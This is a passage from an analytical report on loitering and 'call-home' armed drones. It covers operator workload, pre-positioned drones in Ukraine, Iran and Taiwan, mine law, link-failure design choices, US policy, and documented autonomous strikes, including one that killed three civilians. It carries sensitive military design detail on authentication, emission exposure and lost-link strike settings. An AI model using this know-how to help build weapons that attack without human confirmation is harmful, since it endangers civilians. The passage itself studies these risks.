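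### Hours at a screen

Landing saved the drone's battery, but someone still had to watch its camera. Michael said operator fatigue from watching a screen for hours was one of the main difficulties of the tactic. Watching one drone for 12 hours takes a pilot as much time as 36 flights of 20 minutes. Watching one camera day and night would take two people working 12-hour shifts with no days off. That is far fewer than the 170 or so people needed for a Reaper patrol, but a waiting drone may cover only a few hundred metres of road.

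Malcius, who works for a drone maker, disagrees and counts a lighter workload among the advantages, since the pilot has to act only when a target appears. Both men could be right. If a scout drone or another sensor is looking for the target, the pilot can rest until it finds one, although somebody else may have to watch the scout's video. If the pilot has only the waiting drone's own camera, somebody must watch its video the whole time.

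Michael suggested artificial intelligence as a possible remedy. Software would watch the road and alert a person when a suitable vehicle appeared, which would make the waiting drone a call-home drone. Malcius expects later models to tell types of vehicle apart and to distinguish military equipment from civilian objects. The Hornet's software can already pick out vehicles on a road from the air. Röpke reports that its makers trained it to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but there is no published error rate. There is also no public record of an alert system working for days on a drone on the ground. If one did, a single person could cover several stretches of road, and the number of ambushes would depend less on the number of pilots.

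Michael saw a limit to this remedy. He said that a drone that chose its own target was technically possible but would cross "a critical line", because a human should make that choice. Alerts do not cross that line as long as a person decides what to do about each one. The Azov officer's account shows, however, that a unit can leave the choice of target to a person as a matter of policy while its equipment is able to make that choice itself.

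### How a waiting drone differs from a landmine

Soldiers often compare waiting drones to landmines. A Ukrainian assault regiment wrote that the Russians were increasingly using attack drones "as land mines", and some of the drones in Kursk exploded under vehicles as a mine would. Like mines, waiting drones also make drivers avoid a road or wait for someone to clear it. The important differences are what sets the weapon off and whether anyone can stop it.

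| Weapon | What starts the attack | Can anyone call it off? | How long it stays dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Usually the victim, by pressure or contact | No, somebody has to find it and clear it | Often years |
| Harpy | A radar signal that matches its list | No, once launched | Hours |
| Waiting drone with a pilot | The pilot | Yes, while the link works | Usually hours, with claims of up to two weeks |
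| Waiting drone with alert software (projected) | A person, after the software reports a target | Yes, while the link works | Unknown |

Scharre and Horowitz call a mine "automatic" because a simple mechanical switch sets it off. The switch cannot tell a tank from a school bus of similar weight. A pilot who sees a bus through a waiting drone's camera can leave the drone on the ground. A drone with software that could start an attack by itself would be more selective than a mine, but it would share the mine's main defect, because no person would decide whether to attack a particular vehicle.

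The pilot's control also depends on the battery and the fibre. If either fails while the drone is on the ground, nobody can launch it or bring it back, and its explosive charge stays by the road until someone finds it. Drones that could wait for weeks would cause this problem more often, especially if an army placed them before a war began.

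## Placing armed drones before a fight begins

A force can place an armed drone early in three senses, which can overlap. The drone may be in position before anyone has identified a target there, before a war has started, or inside another state's territory without that state's knowledge. The waiting drones in Ukraine are early only in the first sense, because the war is already under way and both sides expect them.

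| Case | Did people know the target in advance? | Was the war already under way? | Where the drones waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting drones in Ukraine | No | Yes | Near the front |
| Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers, June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Inside Russia |
| Israel's attack on Iranian air defences, June 2025 | Yes | No | Inside Iran |
| Plans for a drone defence of Taiwan | Only the type, such as landing ships | No | Taiwan and the waters around it |

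None of these cases has all three features. A weapon with all three would probably have to be a call-home drone, because otherwise a crew would have to watch its camera for months. The attacks of June 2025 therefore show only part of what a call-home drone could do.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) used 117 FPV drones to attack Russian bombers at airfields, including one in Siberia. Trucks had carried the drones close to the bases. The Russian drivers seem not to have known what they were hauling (Weaver, 2025, *Walking Into Spiderwebs*). The operation, called Spiderweb, took a year, six months and nine days to prepare, according to a Stars and Stripes (2025) account based on a briefing by SBU chief Vasyl Maliuk.

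In June 2025 Ukrainian security officials said the drones had hit 41 aircraft and destroyed 12, but a commemorative page, the Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025*, counts all 41 as destroyed and puts the loss at more than $7 billion. In *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), Janes compared videos of the attack with satellite images from before and after it and found 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged, or 22 at most.

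Eleven of the 12 wrecks were bombers. Weaver estimates that Russia had about 100 bombers of those two types, so it lost roughly a tenth of them outright. Ukrainian sources claimed that the attack hit 34 percent of the aircraft that carry Russia's strategic cruise missiles, based on the higher count in CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. The drones meant for a fifth base never arrived because their munitions exploded on the way.

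People chose the targets. Maliuk said that on the day of the attack each operator received a specific target aircraft, a terrain model and a route. An autopilot could fly the drones to a set point, where the operators appear to have taken over. The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads detonated automatically on reaching the designated target.

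It is uncertain how much the software did in those last seconds. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) mentions reports that engineers used old Soviet aircraft in museums to teach software where a bomber is weakest. CSIS found no public confirmation that software carried out any of the strikes. Weaver, who develops small autonomous drones, thinks the drones in the videos had pilots, because they took off at intervals and flew slowly. In Weaver's view, 20 drones without pilots could have launched at once and given the defenders no time to react.

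In American terms the drones were remotely operated, with a fallback that let some of them finish an attack a person had already assigned. They did not search for targets. The bombers stood in the open at airfields the planners had known about for years, so the drones could travel as cargo until the day of the attack. The think tank CEPA attributes the success to planning, creativity and deception more than to advanced hardware.

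### Israel's drones inside Iran

Twelve days later, on 13 June, Israel began a war against Iran, partly with weapons it already had inside the country. A former intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had worked with the military for at least three years on the groundwork (*Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack*, Euronews, 2025). Officials told ProPublica that the attack itself took more than a year to plan.

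Press reports summarised by the Washington think tank FDD (2025) put the number of small drones in the hundreds. About 70 agents from Iran and neighbouring countries took part in the first wave, using drones and missiles against air defence batteries and ballistic missile launchers.

A senior Israeli intelligence official told ProPublica that the agents destroyed every battery the air force had assigned to them. Iranian media reported that the agents missed their targets and fled without their equipment. Outside analysts have assessed the overall effect but have not tried to count what was destroyed. *Operation Rising Lion*, from the London defence institute RUSI, credits the covert attacks with helping Israel win control of the air early. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) judged that the strikes on launchers had probably hampered Iran's first missile response. But more than 200 Israeli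 aircraft were attacking at the same time and killing Iran's senior commanders, so it is hard to tell how much of the confusion the smuggled weapons caused.

As in Spiderweb, people selected the targets in advance. An Israeli officer told the AP that artificial intelligence helped his colleagues sort through large amounts of intelligence, which they then used to draw up lists of people and sites. Most of the teams in Iran worked from a list of air defence targets supplied by the air force, and planners in Israel could change their orders.

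Accounts differ on who launched the drones. ProPublica and FDD describe teams close to the targets, whereas Task & Purpose places the operators safely outside Iran. Both arrangements may have existed, since TWZ's *Spike Missiles That Destroyed Air Defenses From Inside Iran Were Remotely Operated* reported that Iranian officials said they had found remote-controlled missile launchers. None of these accounts describes a drone that looked for a target by itself.

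An earlier Israeli operation came closer to the call-home design. In November 2020 the Mossad killed a leading Iranian nuclear scientist with a remotely operated machine gun that stood by the road near his weekend house. ProPublica reports that facial recognition software helped to direct the gun. The Mossad had the weapon in place before its target arrived, in a country with which Israel was not openly at war. But the software had to identify only one known man, which is much easier than finding any missile launcher on any road.

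### Taiwan and the American programmes

The plans for Taiwan involve far more drones, and nobody could assign most of them a particular target in advance. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told The Washington Post that he wanted to use drones to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" and delay a Chinese invasion for about a month while other forces arrived.

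In August 2023, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap, expendable drones within 18 to 24 months. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former official who said that only hundreds had arrived by summer 2025. Aviation Today (2025) reported that T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase, also spoke of hundreds, but said thousands more were on contract and called the result "sort of, mission accomplished".

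Besides the problem of numbers, some systems were unreliable or had existed only as concepts when the Pentagon chose them, according to Responsible Statecraft, which drew on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command many different drones at once. A force of drones that call a human to confirm targets would need such software even more, since somebody would have to sort the calls and pass each to a person free to answer.

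In late 2025 the Pentagon dissolved Replicator and gave its work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026). The group received $225.9 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and the Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for 2027. These figures exaggerate the growth because the 2027 request combines the department's spending on all unmanned systems, as an official explained in Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*.

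In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a separate command for robotic warfare under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months after his proposal, an internal memo set deadlines for organising it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). These budgets and plans do not show how many drones the United States keeps ready near Taiwan or how long any of them could wait unattended.

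Taiwan wants more than 200,000 aerial drones and 1,300 drone boats. It has some attack drones but is far from being able to carry out the plan, according to Hindustan Times' *See the Drone 'Hellscape' That Taiwan Hopes Will Stop China*. Hanacek and Richards, in *The Arsenal of Autonomy*, put Taiwan's output at 8,000 to 10,000 drones a year, against a target of 180,000 by 2028. At 10,000 a year, Taiwan would need 20 years to build 200,000.

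Funding is also uncertain. The Hindustan Times article describes a special budget of $7 billion over six years. Kessler reports in *Can Taiwan Build Drones?* that the opposition, which controls the legislature, rejected the six-year model and passed a bill requiring lawmakers to renew the spending every year.

### Drones as a deterrent

Raymond Greene, the senior American diplomat in Taipei, argues that nothing would deter a war more effectively than turning Taiwan into a "hornet's nest" of drones. The reasoning is that China might attack if its leaders expected to land troops before Taiwan and the United States could react. Drones already in place could strike an invasion fleet in the first hours, so those leaders would have to expect heavy losses. Drones on Taiwan's coast would also pose little threat to a country that did not invade.

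Unattended operation would help this strategy because Taiwan could not keep thousands of operators at screens through years of peace. Drones that searched by themselves could also let Taiwan raise its readiness in a crisis without a large, visible mobilisation that China might mistake for preparations to attack.

The drones might not work. Stacie Pettyjohn and Molly Campbell of the think tank CNAS, whose report on the plan is quoted in the Hindustan Times article, expect a Chinese fleet to cross the strait behind air patrols, jammers and decoys. Jamming could stop a drone from contacting an operator to confirm a target, and decoys could fill operators' screens with false targets. If the drone force takes six years to build, Chinese leaders who expect it to work also have a reason to attack before Taiwan finishes it.

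The deterrence argument does not extend easily to drones hidden inside another country. A government cannot be deterred by weapons it does not know about, and if it is told about them, it will search for them. Past attacks may still have some deterrent effect. After Spiderweb, Weaver wrote, Russia had to treat every shipping container as a possible launch site. But that suspicion falls on ordinary trade. Huge traffic jams reportedly formed as Russian officials inspected lorries, and Russian ports alone handle the equivalent of more than six million standard containers a year.

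### Surprise, discovery and false detection

Benjamin Jensen, in CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots*, argues that hidden drones combined with long-range strikes take away a defender's warning. Leaders who once had hours or days to manage a crisis might have minutes. He also thinks cheap attacks from inside a country make threats and red lines less credible, since a state can gamble without risking much itself. Yet he also urges the United States to develop tactics for covertly planting autonomous sensors and munitions. If several states followed that advice, each would face the short warning time that worries him.

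The Iranian case supports the point about surprise. Israel attacked on a Friday, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to hold a sixth round of talks. Iranian officials had apparently assumed that Israel would not attack while the talks continued. A government that remembers this may feel less safe during negotiations and keep its forces on higher alert.

Hidden weapons also lose their value once the other side finds them, which gives their owner a reason to use them early. The evidence on how soon they are found is mixed. The SBU kept its secret for a year and a half, and Mossad veterans told ProPublica that equipment can stay in safe houses in Iran for years. Those weapons were in storage, but a drone standing outdoors near its target with a working camera and link would be easier to find. Police also search harder when tension rises, so the pressure to strike first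 would be greatest when leaders most needed time.

Discovery of the drones could provoke a crisis even if their owner had no plan to attack. If a farmer found three armed drones near a radar station, the government would not know how many others there were, or whether the owner had placed them as a precaution or for an attack that night. Iran found vehicles carrying small drones only after Israel had attacked, so that case is not evidence of how a government would react in peacetime.

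Spiderweb carried a further risk because it targeted bombers that are part of Russia's nuclear forces. A state that fears losing such forces to hidden drones may disperse them or make them quicker to launch. Russia's declared retaliation was conventional. It fired hundreds of drones and dozens of missiles at Ukraine, but Spiderweb may not have been the only reason, since Russia was already attacking Ukrainian cities regularly and Ukraine had bombed the bridge to Crimea two days after the drone attack. Such an attack need not lead to nuclear war, but this one came three years into a war, and two nuclear powers in a peacetime crisis might react differently.

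Either side's systems could make mistaken detections. Weaver expects defenders to have only seconds to react to a low-flying swarm, so they would need automatic defences, and he considers some false alarms inevitable. Chinese warships routinely patrol around Taiwan, and a drone looking for landing ships might report an exercise as an invasion. If the drone has to call a person, that person can compare the report with other intelligence before anyone fires. This check is an advantage in a crisis, but only if the drone has no setting that lets it attack when the link fails.

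### What wargames have found

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) put national security professionals through simulated crises in which some lost a drone and others lost a crewed aircraft. Those who lost a drone responded with more restraint, which gives some reason to think that a clash between machines would be less likely to spread. The study does not show how a government would react to finding an armed drone hidden on its soil, which would itself be a sign of possible attack.

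*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes a RAND wargame about a future crisis in East Asia in which the forces relied heavily on AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that replacing troops with machines may not reassure allies. This counts against relying on drones alone to protect Taiwan, because a government that puts its own troops at risk shows it is prepared to fight.

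A single game can show how a crisis might go wrong, but not how often it would. More recent work on hidden drones draws mostly on the attacks of 2025. Weaver published five days after Spiderweb, and Jensen wrote while the fighting in Iran continued. Their arguments about lost warning time are plausible, but neither tested them against a crisis in which leaders found the weapons and chose not to fight.

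### Weapons left behind

The attackers in Iran had orders to leave little or nothing behind, but Iranian officials displayed parts of missile launchers and said that they had found a three-storey drone workshop, more than 200 kilograms of explosives and two trucks loaded with drones. An Israeli military official told TWZ that the assembly sites were no longer in use, and other officials told ProPublica that the finds were insignificant. In Russia the trucks blew up after the launch, according to CSIS, which kept the equipment out of Russian hands but endangered anyone nearby.

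Secrecy makes it more likely that someone will forget a weapon. Maliuk said the people who built the drones did not know what they were for, and that those who built the containers did not know drones would go inside. If the few who know the whole plan die or lose their jobs, there may be nobody left who knows where the weapons are.

A call-home drone may still be working after a ceasefire. The person who answers its calls can then refuse every strike, provided the army still has someone on duty and the communication link works. But if the drone is allowed to attack when no one answers, it could kill people after the fighting has stopped.

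The nearest existing rules are in the 1996 Amended Protocol II of the CCW, which covers mines, booby traps and similar devices. It defines a mine as a munition designed to explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. A drone that attacked any passing lorry without human confirmation might fit that definition, but a waiting drone that a pilot launches does not fit it well. The protocol has stricter rules for remotely delivered mines, which artillery, missiles or aircraft scatter from a distance.

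| Rule for remotely delivered mines | What it would mean for waiting drones |
|---|---|
| At least 90 percent of anti-personnel mines must destroy themselves within 30 days | A timer could do this, but the explosion could hurt people nearby |
| No more than one anti-personnel mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days | A flat battery could disable the drone, unless it can recharge itself |
| The army must record the area, number and type of mines and when it laid them | A drone could report its position while its link works, but not if it moved afterwards |
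| The army must warn civilians where circumstances permit | A warning would give away an ambush, so armies would probably claim the exception |

The 30- and 120-day limits apply to anti-personnel mines. Remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines, the closer comparison for most waiting drones, need self-destruction or similar mechanisms only "to the extent feasible". Under the protocol, a munition can be deactivated by its battery running out, provided this is irreversible. The containers in Spiderweb had a power supply that kept the drones charged, and a similar arrangement would defeat the purpose of that rule.

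A drone that agents bring in by truck would probably not count as remotely delivered. It might instead count as one of the protocol's "other devices", which include munitions that people put in place by hand and set off by remote control. The protocol requires armies to record those too, to share the records after the fighting, and to clear the weapons or help clear them, but an intelligence service that denies placing a weapon is unlikely to share its records.

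Protocol V, added in 2003, deals with other unexploded and abandoned munitions. It gives the main duty of clearance to whoever controls the land, so the country where someone hid the drones would have to do most of the clearing. Both protocols are laws for armed conflict and contain little about a drone that one state hides in another in peacetime. Taiwan, where the largest of these plans would take effect, is not a party to the convention.

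## The call home, and what happens when nobody answers

A call-home drone needs a person only for the length of a call. During the call, the person has to receive enough information to judge the target, and the answer has to reach the drone before the target leaves. Jamming, a hill that blocks the signal or an operator busy with another drone can prevent either. Armed forces do not publish the messages their drones send or the delays they plan for, so the timings below are worked examples. The evidence about strikes without a call comes from tests and from the war in Ukraine.

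### What the person receives

The shortest useful message is a line of text with a label such as "missile launcher", a position, a time and a confidence score. The score measures how closely the object resembles the examples the software learned from. It does not indicate who is standing next to the launcher. A score of 90 percent does not mean that the software is right nine times in ten unless its makers have confirmed this in similar conditions.

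A still picture lets the person check the label and look for civilians. A clip also shows movement, such as a crane swinging round on what had looked like a launcher.

The drone could send any of these by direct radio, through a relay drone, by satellite or along an optical fibre. The time a message takes depends mostly on its size and the link's capacity. The sizes in this table are assumed round numbers.

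| Message | Assumed size | Slow link (10 kilobits a second) | Fast link (1 megabit a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, score and position | 200 bytes | 0.2 seconds | Almost instant |
| One still picture | 100 kilobytes | 80 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Ten-second clip | 1 megabyte | 13 minutes | 8 seconds |

Distance adds little delay to the call. A message takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a satellite 36,000 kilometres above the equator and back down.

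The operator may want more than the first message contains, such as a closer picture, a wider view of the road or a few more minutes of tracking. A drone in the air can provide most of this, but doing so takes time and further transmissions. A drone on the ground must take off to change its position. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires controls that make clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take on its own, but it sets no minimum for what an operator must see before approving a strike.

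### How old the picture is

Suppose a drone photographs a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour, or one kilometre a minute. On the slow link the picture takes 80 seconds to arrive. If the person needs 30 seconds to turn to it and 45 seconds to decide, the answer reaches the drone about 155 seconds after it took the picture, and the launcher has moved 2.6 kilometres. On the fast link the launcher still moves about 1.3 kilometres, because the person's 75 seconds make up nearly all of the delay.

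A flying drone can make up for this by following the vehicle. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises a report on artificial intelligence in the war by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. One widely used Ukrainian guidance system can track targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour, and target recognition works at an average of one kilometre in combat. A launcher would cover that kilometre in a minute, so it might pass a waiting drone before the answer came, even if the drone called as soon as it recognised the launcher and used the fast link.

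The drone keeps the launcher's position up to date by following it, but the person's approval is still based on the old picture. Two minutes later the launcher may be in a village or next to a bus. The drone could send a new picture before it dives and give the person a chance to cancel. That would take another 80 seconds on the slow link, so a commander would be tempted to skip this check.

### How each side knows the other is genuine

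The person needs to know a call comes from one of their own drones, and the drone must accept answers only from its own side. The usual method is to load a secret key into both ends before launch. Every message then carries a code that only a holder of the key can produce, and a time or serial number so that an enemy cannot record an approval and replay it later.

An enemy who finds a drone beside a road can take it, along with the cryptographic key inside. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Ukrainian researchers could read the terrain pictures and code on a computer taken from Russian drones because the data was unencrypted. If a captured key also worked for other drones, the enemy could reject their strike requests or approve strikes of its own choosing. Giving each drone a different key would limit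 the damage. The American directive requires protection against tampering in proportion to the harm an intruder could do.

No key protects against a decoy, because a genuine call from a genuine drone can contain a picture of an inflatable launcher.

### How a call can reveal the drone

Anyone with suitable receivers can detect a radio transmission and, with receivers in two places, work out roughly where it came from. A drone that has stayed silent for three days may therefore reveal itself when it finds a target and calls its operator. A beam pointed at a satellite is harder to pick up from the ground. An optical fibre avoids the problem, but its length limits how far the drone can be from its operator.

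A longer message gives the enemy more time to find its source. On the slow link, a line of text takes a fifth of a second and a picture takes more than a minute, so commanders who want to keep a drone hidden have a reason to let it send only a label and a position. That gives the person confirming the target almost nothing to check. Commanders could also forbid the drone to transmit until it finds something, but then nobody would know until that point whether it still worked. This reasoning is based on how radio works, and combat data on how often these things happen are lacking.

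### What the drone can do when the link fails

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls the link to an operator the shared weakness of today's unmanned systems. Jamming, terrain, distance or the curvature of the earth can cut it. The drone may be unable to detect which of these cut the link, or whether the link works and the operator is handling another call. An automatic receipt from the control station would distinguish a failed link from a busy operator. Without one, a drone set to strike after two minutes without a reply would also strike when its operator had too many calls to answer.

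Designers have five basic choices. The table splits the last one by whether a person has already approved the particular target, because that makes a great difference.

| What the drone does | Missed targets | Lost drones | Wrong deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aborts the attack and goes on searching | The target in view usually escapes | Few at first, more as the search continues | None from this attack |
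| Returns to its base | The target in view and any that come later | Few, if the drone can navigate alone and has enough power | Few, mainly from crashes |
| Waits for the link to come back | Those that leave in the meantime | More, because a circling drone is exposed to fire | Few if it calls again with a new picture, more if it acts on an old approval |
| Goes inert by disarming itself for good | All later ones | Always one | Few, although someone may have to clear the explosive |
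| Strikes a target that a person has approved | Few | Only the one used in the attack, if it is expendable | Those caused by changes since the approval |
| Strikes any target of a permitted type in a permitted area | Fewest | Only the one used in the attack, if it is expendable | Probably the most, since no person has seen the target |

Suppose jamming cuts off 100 drones, each with one vehicle in view that its software has identified as a launcher, and the software is right about 90 of them. If all the drones break off, 90 launchers escape and nobody dies by mistake. If all of them strike, they attack the 90 launchers and ten other vehicles, whose drivers may be civilians. With a working link, a person could have refused those ten strikes, though people miss some errors. The figure of 90 is an assumption, and the software could misidentify far more vehicles on a road with heavy civilian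 traffic.

An enemy can also exploit whichever response the designers choose. If the drones fly home when they lose contact, a jammer can clear the area of drones. If they strike instead, jamming removes the person from every decision in the area, and the drones' own army could cause this by accident when it jams the enemy. Combining responses avoids some of these problems. A drone could wait ten minutes, give up that target, resume its search without attacking, and disarm itself when its permitted hours run out.

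*Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a test of the waiting option, though with computers on the ground and no weapons. Scaleout Systems, a Swedish AI company, ran the test for the Swedish Air Force. Engineers weakened and then cut one computer's connection. The computer kept analysing images and stored what it detected. When the connection came back, it sent a signal that it was still running, then its most urgent alerts, then its routine data. An armed drone's hour-old alert about a launcher would be useful intelligence, but a person could not sensibly approve a strike on the launcher without a new picture.

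### What the American rules require

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive had an explicit rule about lost links for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If communications degraded or failed, the system was not allowed to "autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" that a person had not already selected.

The January 2023 version has no such sentence, and its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon makes no exception for a lost link. A call-home drone that loses contact after a person has approved a target may therefore finish the attack and still count as semi-autonomous. A drone set to pick a new target by itself would normally need the senior review for autonomous weapons.

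The change is smaller than it looks, because the old rule applied only to semi-autonomous weapons, and senior officials could already approve autonomous ones. But designers once had a direct instruction about lost links, and now they have to work out the answer from a definition and a review procedure. If changing how a weapon operates would put it in the group that needs senior approval, commanders must get that approval first, so a unit could not properly switch on a lost-link strike setting by itself.

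The directive also requires a weapon to break off or get further input once it is outside its permitted area or hours. A drone without a link can only break off. The rule does not cover a drone that loses contact while still inside those limits. The directive counts poor communications and jamming among the causes of failure, and requires designers to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". It says this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

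Long periods out of contact raise a further problem if the software keeps learning, as it did on the disconnected computer in the Swedish test. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a change in a weapon's operating state, for example through machine learning, would require new testing. A drone whose software changed during a week by a road could not be retested before its next attack.

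The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. Gallego asked the defense secretary what would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgment. The update had not appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, which relays a Washington Post report.

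### The pressure to do without the call

In Ukraine, jamming often breaks the link during the last part of an attack, so both armies have given drones software that steers them into a target by themselves. The Decoder reports that CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers about the effect. Based on those interviews, FPV drones with this guidance hit their targets 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent without it. A unit that used to need eight or nine drones to hit a target often needs only one or two.

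These figures are strong evidence for onboard guidance, even allowing for manufacturers' interest in reporting good results. They do not support removing the person, because in these attacks an operator had normally chosen the target before the software took over. The weapons specialist McAuliffe describes a Ukrainian drone that lost its link in November 2025 but still hit the Russian tank a person had selected. McAuliffe also mentions a guidance package that covers the last 500 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres a second, roughly the speed of one in a Swedish test, covers that distance in 25 seconds.

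A call-home drone that can steer itself to the target would need its link only until the person answered. If jamming blocks the call itself, even this drone has to either let the target go or attack without confirmation.

Staffing adds to the pressure to drop the call. CSIS counts three to six people for a typical strike by one FPV drone, including a pilot, someone watching sensors and a commander who makes the decision. A drone that calls home would still need someone to answer it, and dropping the call would remove the need for anyone after launch.

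Lorenz Meier, chief executive of the American drone software company Auterion, told Bloomberg that drones using its technology had carried out about 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI reports. Hundreds of strikes had used automatic target recognition. Meier said a person must currently confirm any target the software chooses, though a system without this step was technically possible.

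The company's own total of 6,000 strikes can easily mislead, because in most of them a person may have pointed out the target and the drone steered itself there, which the Pentagon would class as semi-autonomous. Auterion demonstrated that kind of attack for Bloomberg at a farm in Maryland. An operator marked a tank about 200 metres away and assigned a part of it to each of five small drones, which hit it one after another with chalk charges. The few hundred strikes with target recognition are the closest published parallel to a call home, but Meier gave no figures for how often people refused a proposed target or how long they took to decide.

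Auterion is also one of 27 companies in Swarm Forge, a Pentagon programme to develop groups of drones that work together. In an earlier trial at a National Guard base in Florida, its drones destroyed three inflatable tanks in a coordinated attack. RTVI does not report whether a person confirmed each tank as a target. Another round was due in September 2026, with Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Palantir among the competitors.

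### Strikes without a call

Rabechault and Zamora wrote in *'A moral red line'?*, a November 2026 AFP report, that autonomous weapons of this kind were not yet in widespread use, though analysts had noted their use by Russia in Ukraine and in American attacks on Iran. The report does not identify any American weapon. More detail is available on five other cases, and the evidence for them varies widely.

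**Russia's V2U.** McAuliffe dates the V2U's first use to early 2025. Ukrainian analysts found an Nvidia computer with decision-making software in recovered drones. Those from late 2025 had no equipment for outside communication, so nobody could have steered them or called them off after launch. That alone does not prove software chose the targets, since a drone without a radio can fly to programmed coordinates.

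CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* is inconsistent about the V2U. It states that nobody has fielded complete autonomy on board a drone and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but it later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. According to McAuliffe, Russia considers a weapon to be under human control if people can set its limits or deactivate it, even if nobody checks each strike beforehand. If a drone has no radio, its operators can only set its limits.

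On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone came down towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Russian operators had programmed the drone to reach the station, and Ukrainian investigators concluded that its software then chose the exact target, probably propane tanks. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that both sides had previously used AI to hit targets an operator had selected.

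The many outlets that carried the story relied on one New York Times investigation, published on 24 August. Its evidence is better than in most such cases. About five other drones flew with this one and none gave off radio signals, according to Proto Thema's *Επεξεργαστές της Nvidia έφεραν τα ρωσικά drones που σκότωσαν τρεις Ουκρανούς*. The journalists also saw two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, and Nvidia confirmed that the computers in their photographs were its products. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explains that the missing antennas would prove little by themselves. The stronger evidence is the code, which Ukrainian experts read as instructions to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks.

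Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who co-wrote *Defining Autonomy*, told the newspaper that if the findings held up, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this type. The Insider repeats her judgment without that condition. The investigators were Ukrainian, and part of their evidence came from other drones, so it is very likely but not certain that software chose the target that day.

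A confirmation call might not have saved the three. People had already sent the drone to a petrol station in a city, and the victims died because it flew into a wall on the way. A call would have helped only if the person answering had seen people nearby and been willing to refuse.

**The "Terminator" test.** Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian games entrepreneur who now has a drone company, told New Scientist about a test held roughly two years before its June 2026 report. Small drones flew towards the front, switched to a mode called "Terminator" and attacked targets within a set area. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* relays the account that the drones had no connection to anyone in this mode, so nobody could watch or stop them. People decided only that the drones could attack anything their software recognised inside the area.

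McAuliffe, apparently writing about the same test, places it near Bakhmut. She also cites other reports that the drones were following a programme, which would cast doubt on whether they chose their targets. The claim rests on one named person, who has a company in the business. It is also hard to check, because without a video link the drones would have sent back no record of what they hit.

Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, told The Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea over several months. It attacked fuel stores and military equipment and killed no civilians, according to Цензор.НЕТ's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*. Fedorov was in a position to know about the tests, so it is credible that they took place. The claim that no civilians died is harder to accept without evidence from the ground, which Russia controls.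 McAuliffe writes that Ukraine has not mass-produced the drone and that the Ukrainian defence ministry's guidelines require a person to verify targets. If both accounts are right, the tests were an exception to the guidelines.

In a January 2026 demonstration, the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors flew a drone from its ALMA programme over a range in Sweden. Scaleout's software found several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. The drone then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive on it, as TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports. People had set the limits of the mission, and one of them pressed a button to start it. BAE's press release left out the strike.

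The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, according to Tom's Hardware. That leaves at most two minutes for everything after the search, and a confirmation over the slow link in the example above would take two and a half.

Scaleout published a video, so this is the best documented of the five cases, but it was also the most controlled. A pilot stood by to take over and the drone stayed connected throughout, which in American terms makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. The software did not need the link to choose or attack the vehicle, but nobody cut the link, so the flight does not show how the drone would behave after losing it.

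## What a human confirmation is worth

When a call gets through, the protection a person's answer gives depends on how often the software calls about the wrong thing, how many calls compete for the person's attention, and how well people check a machine's suggestions. Armed forces have not published these figures for any call-home drone, but an example with invented numbers can show how they combine, and experiments on operators give some idea of which numbers are realistic.

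### One day with a hundred drones

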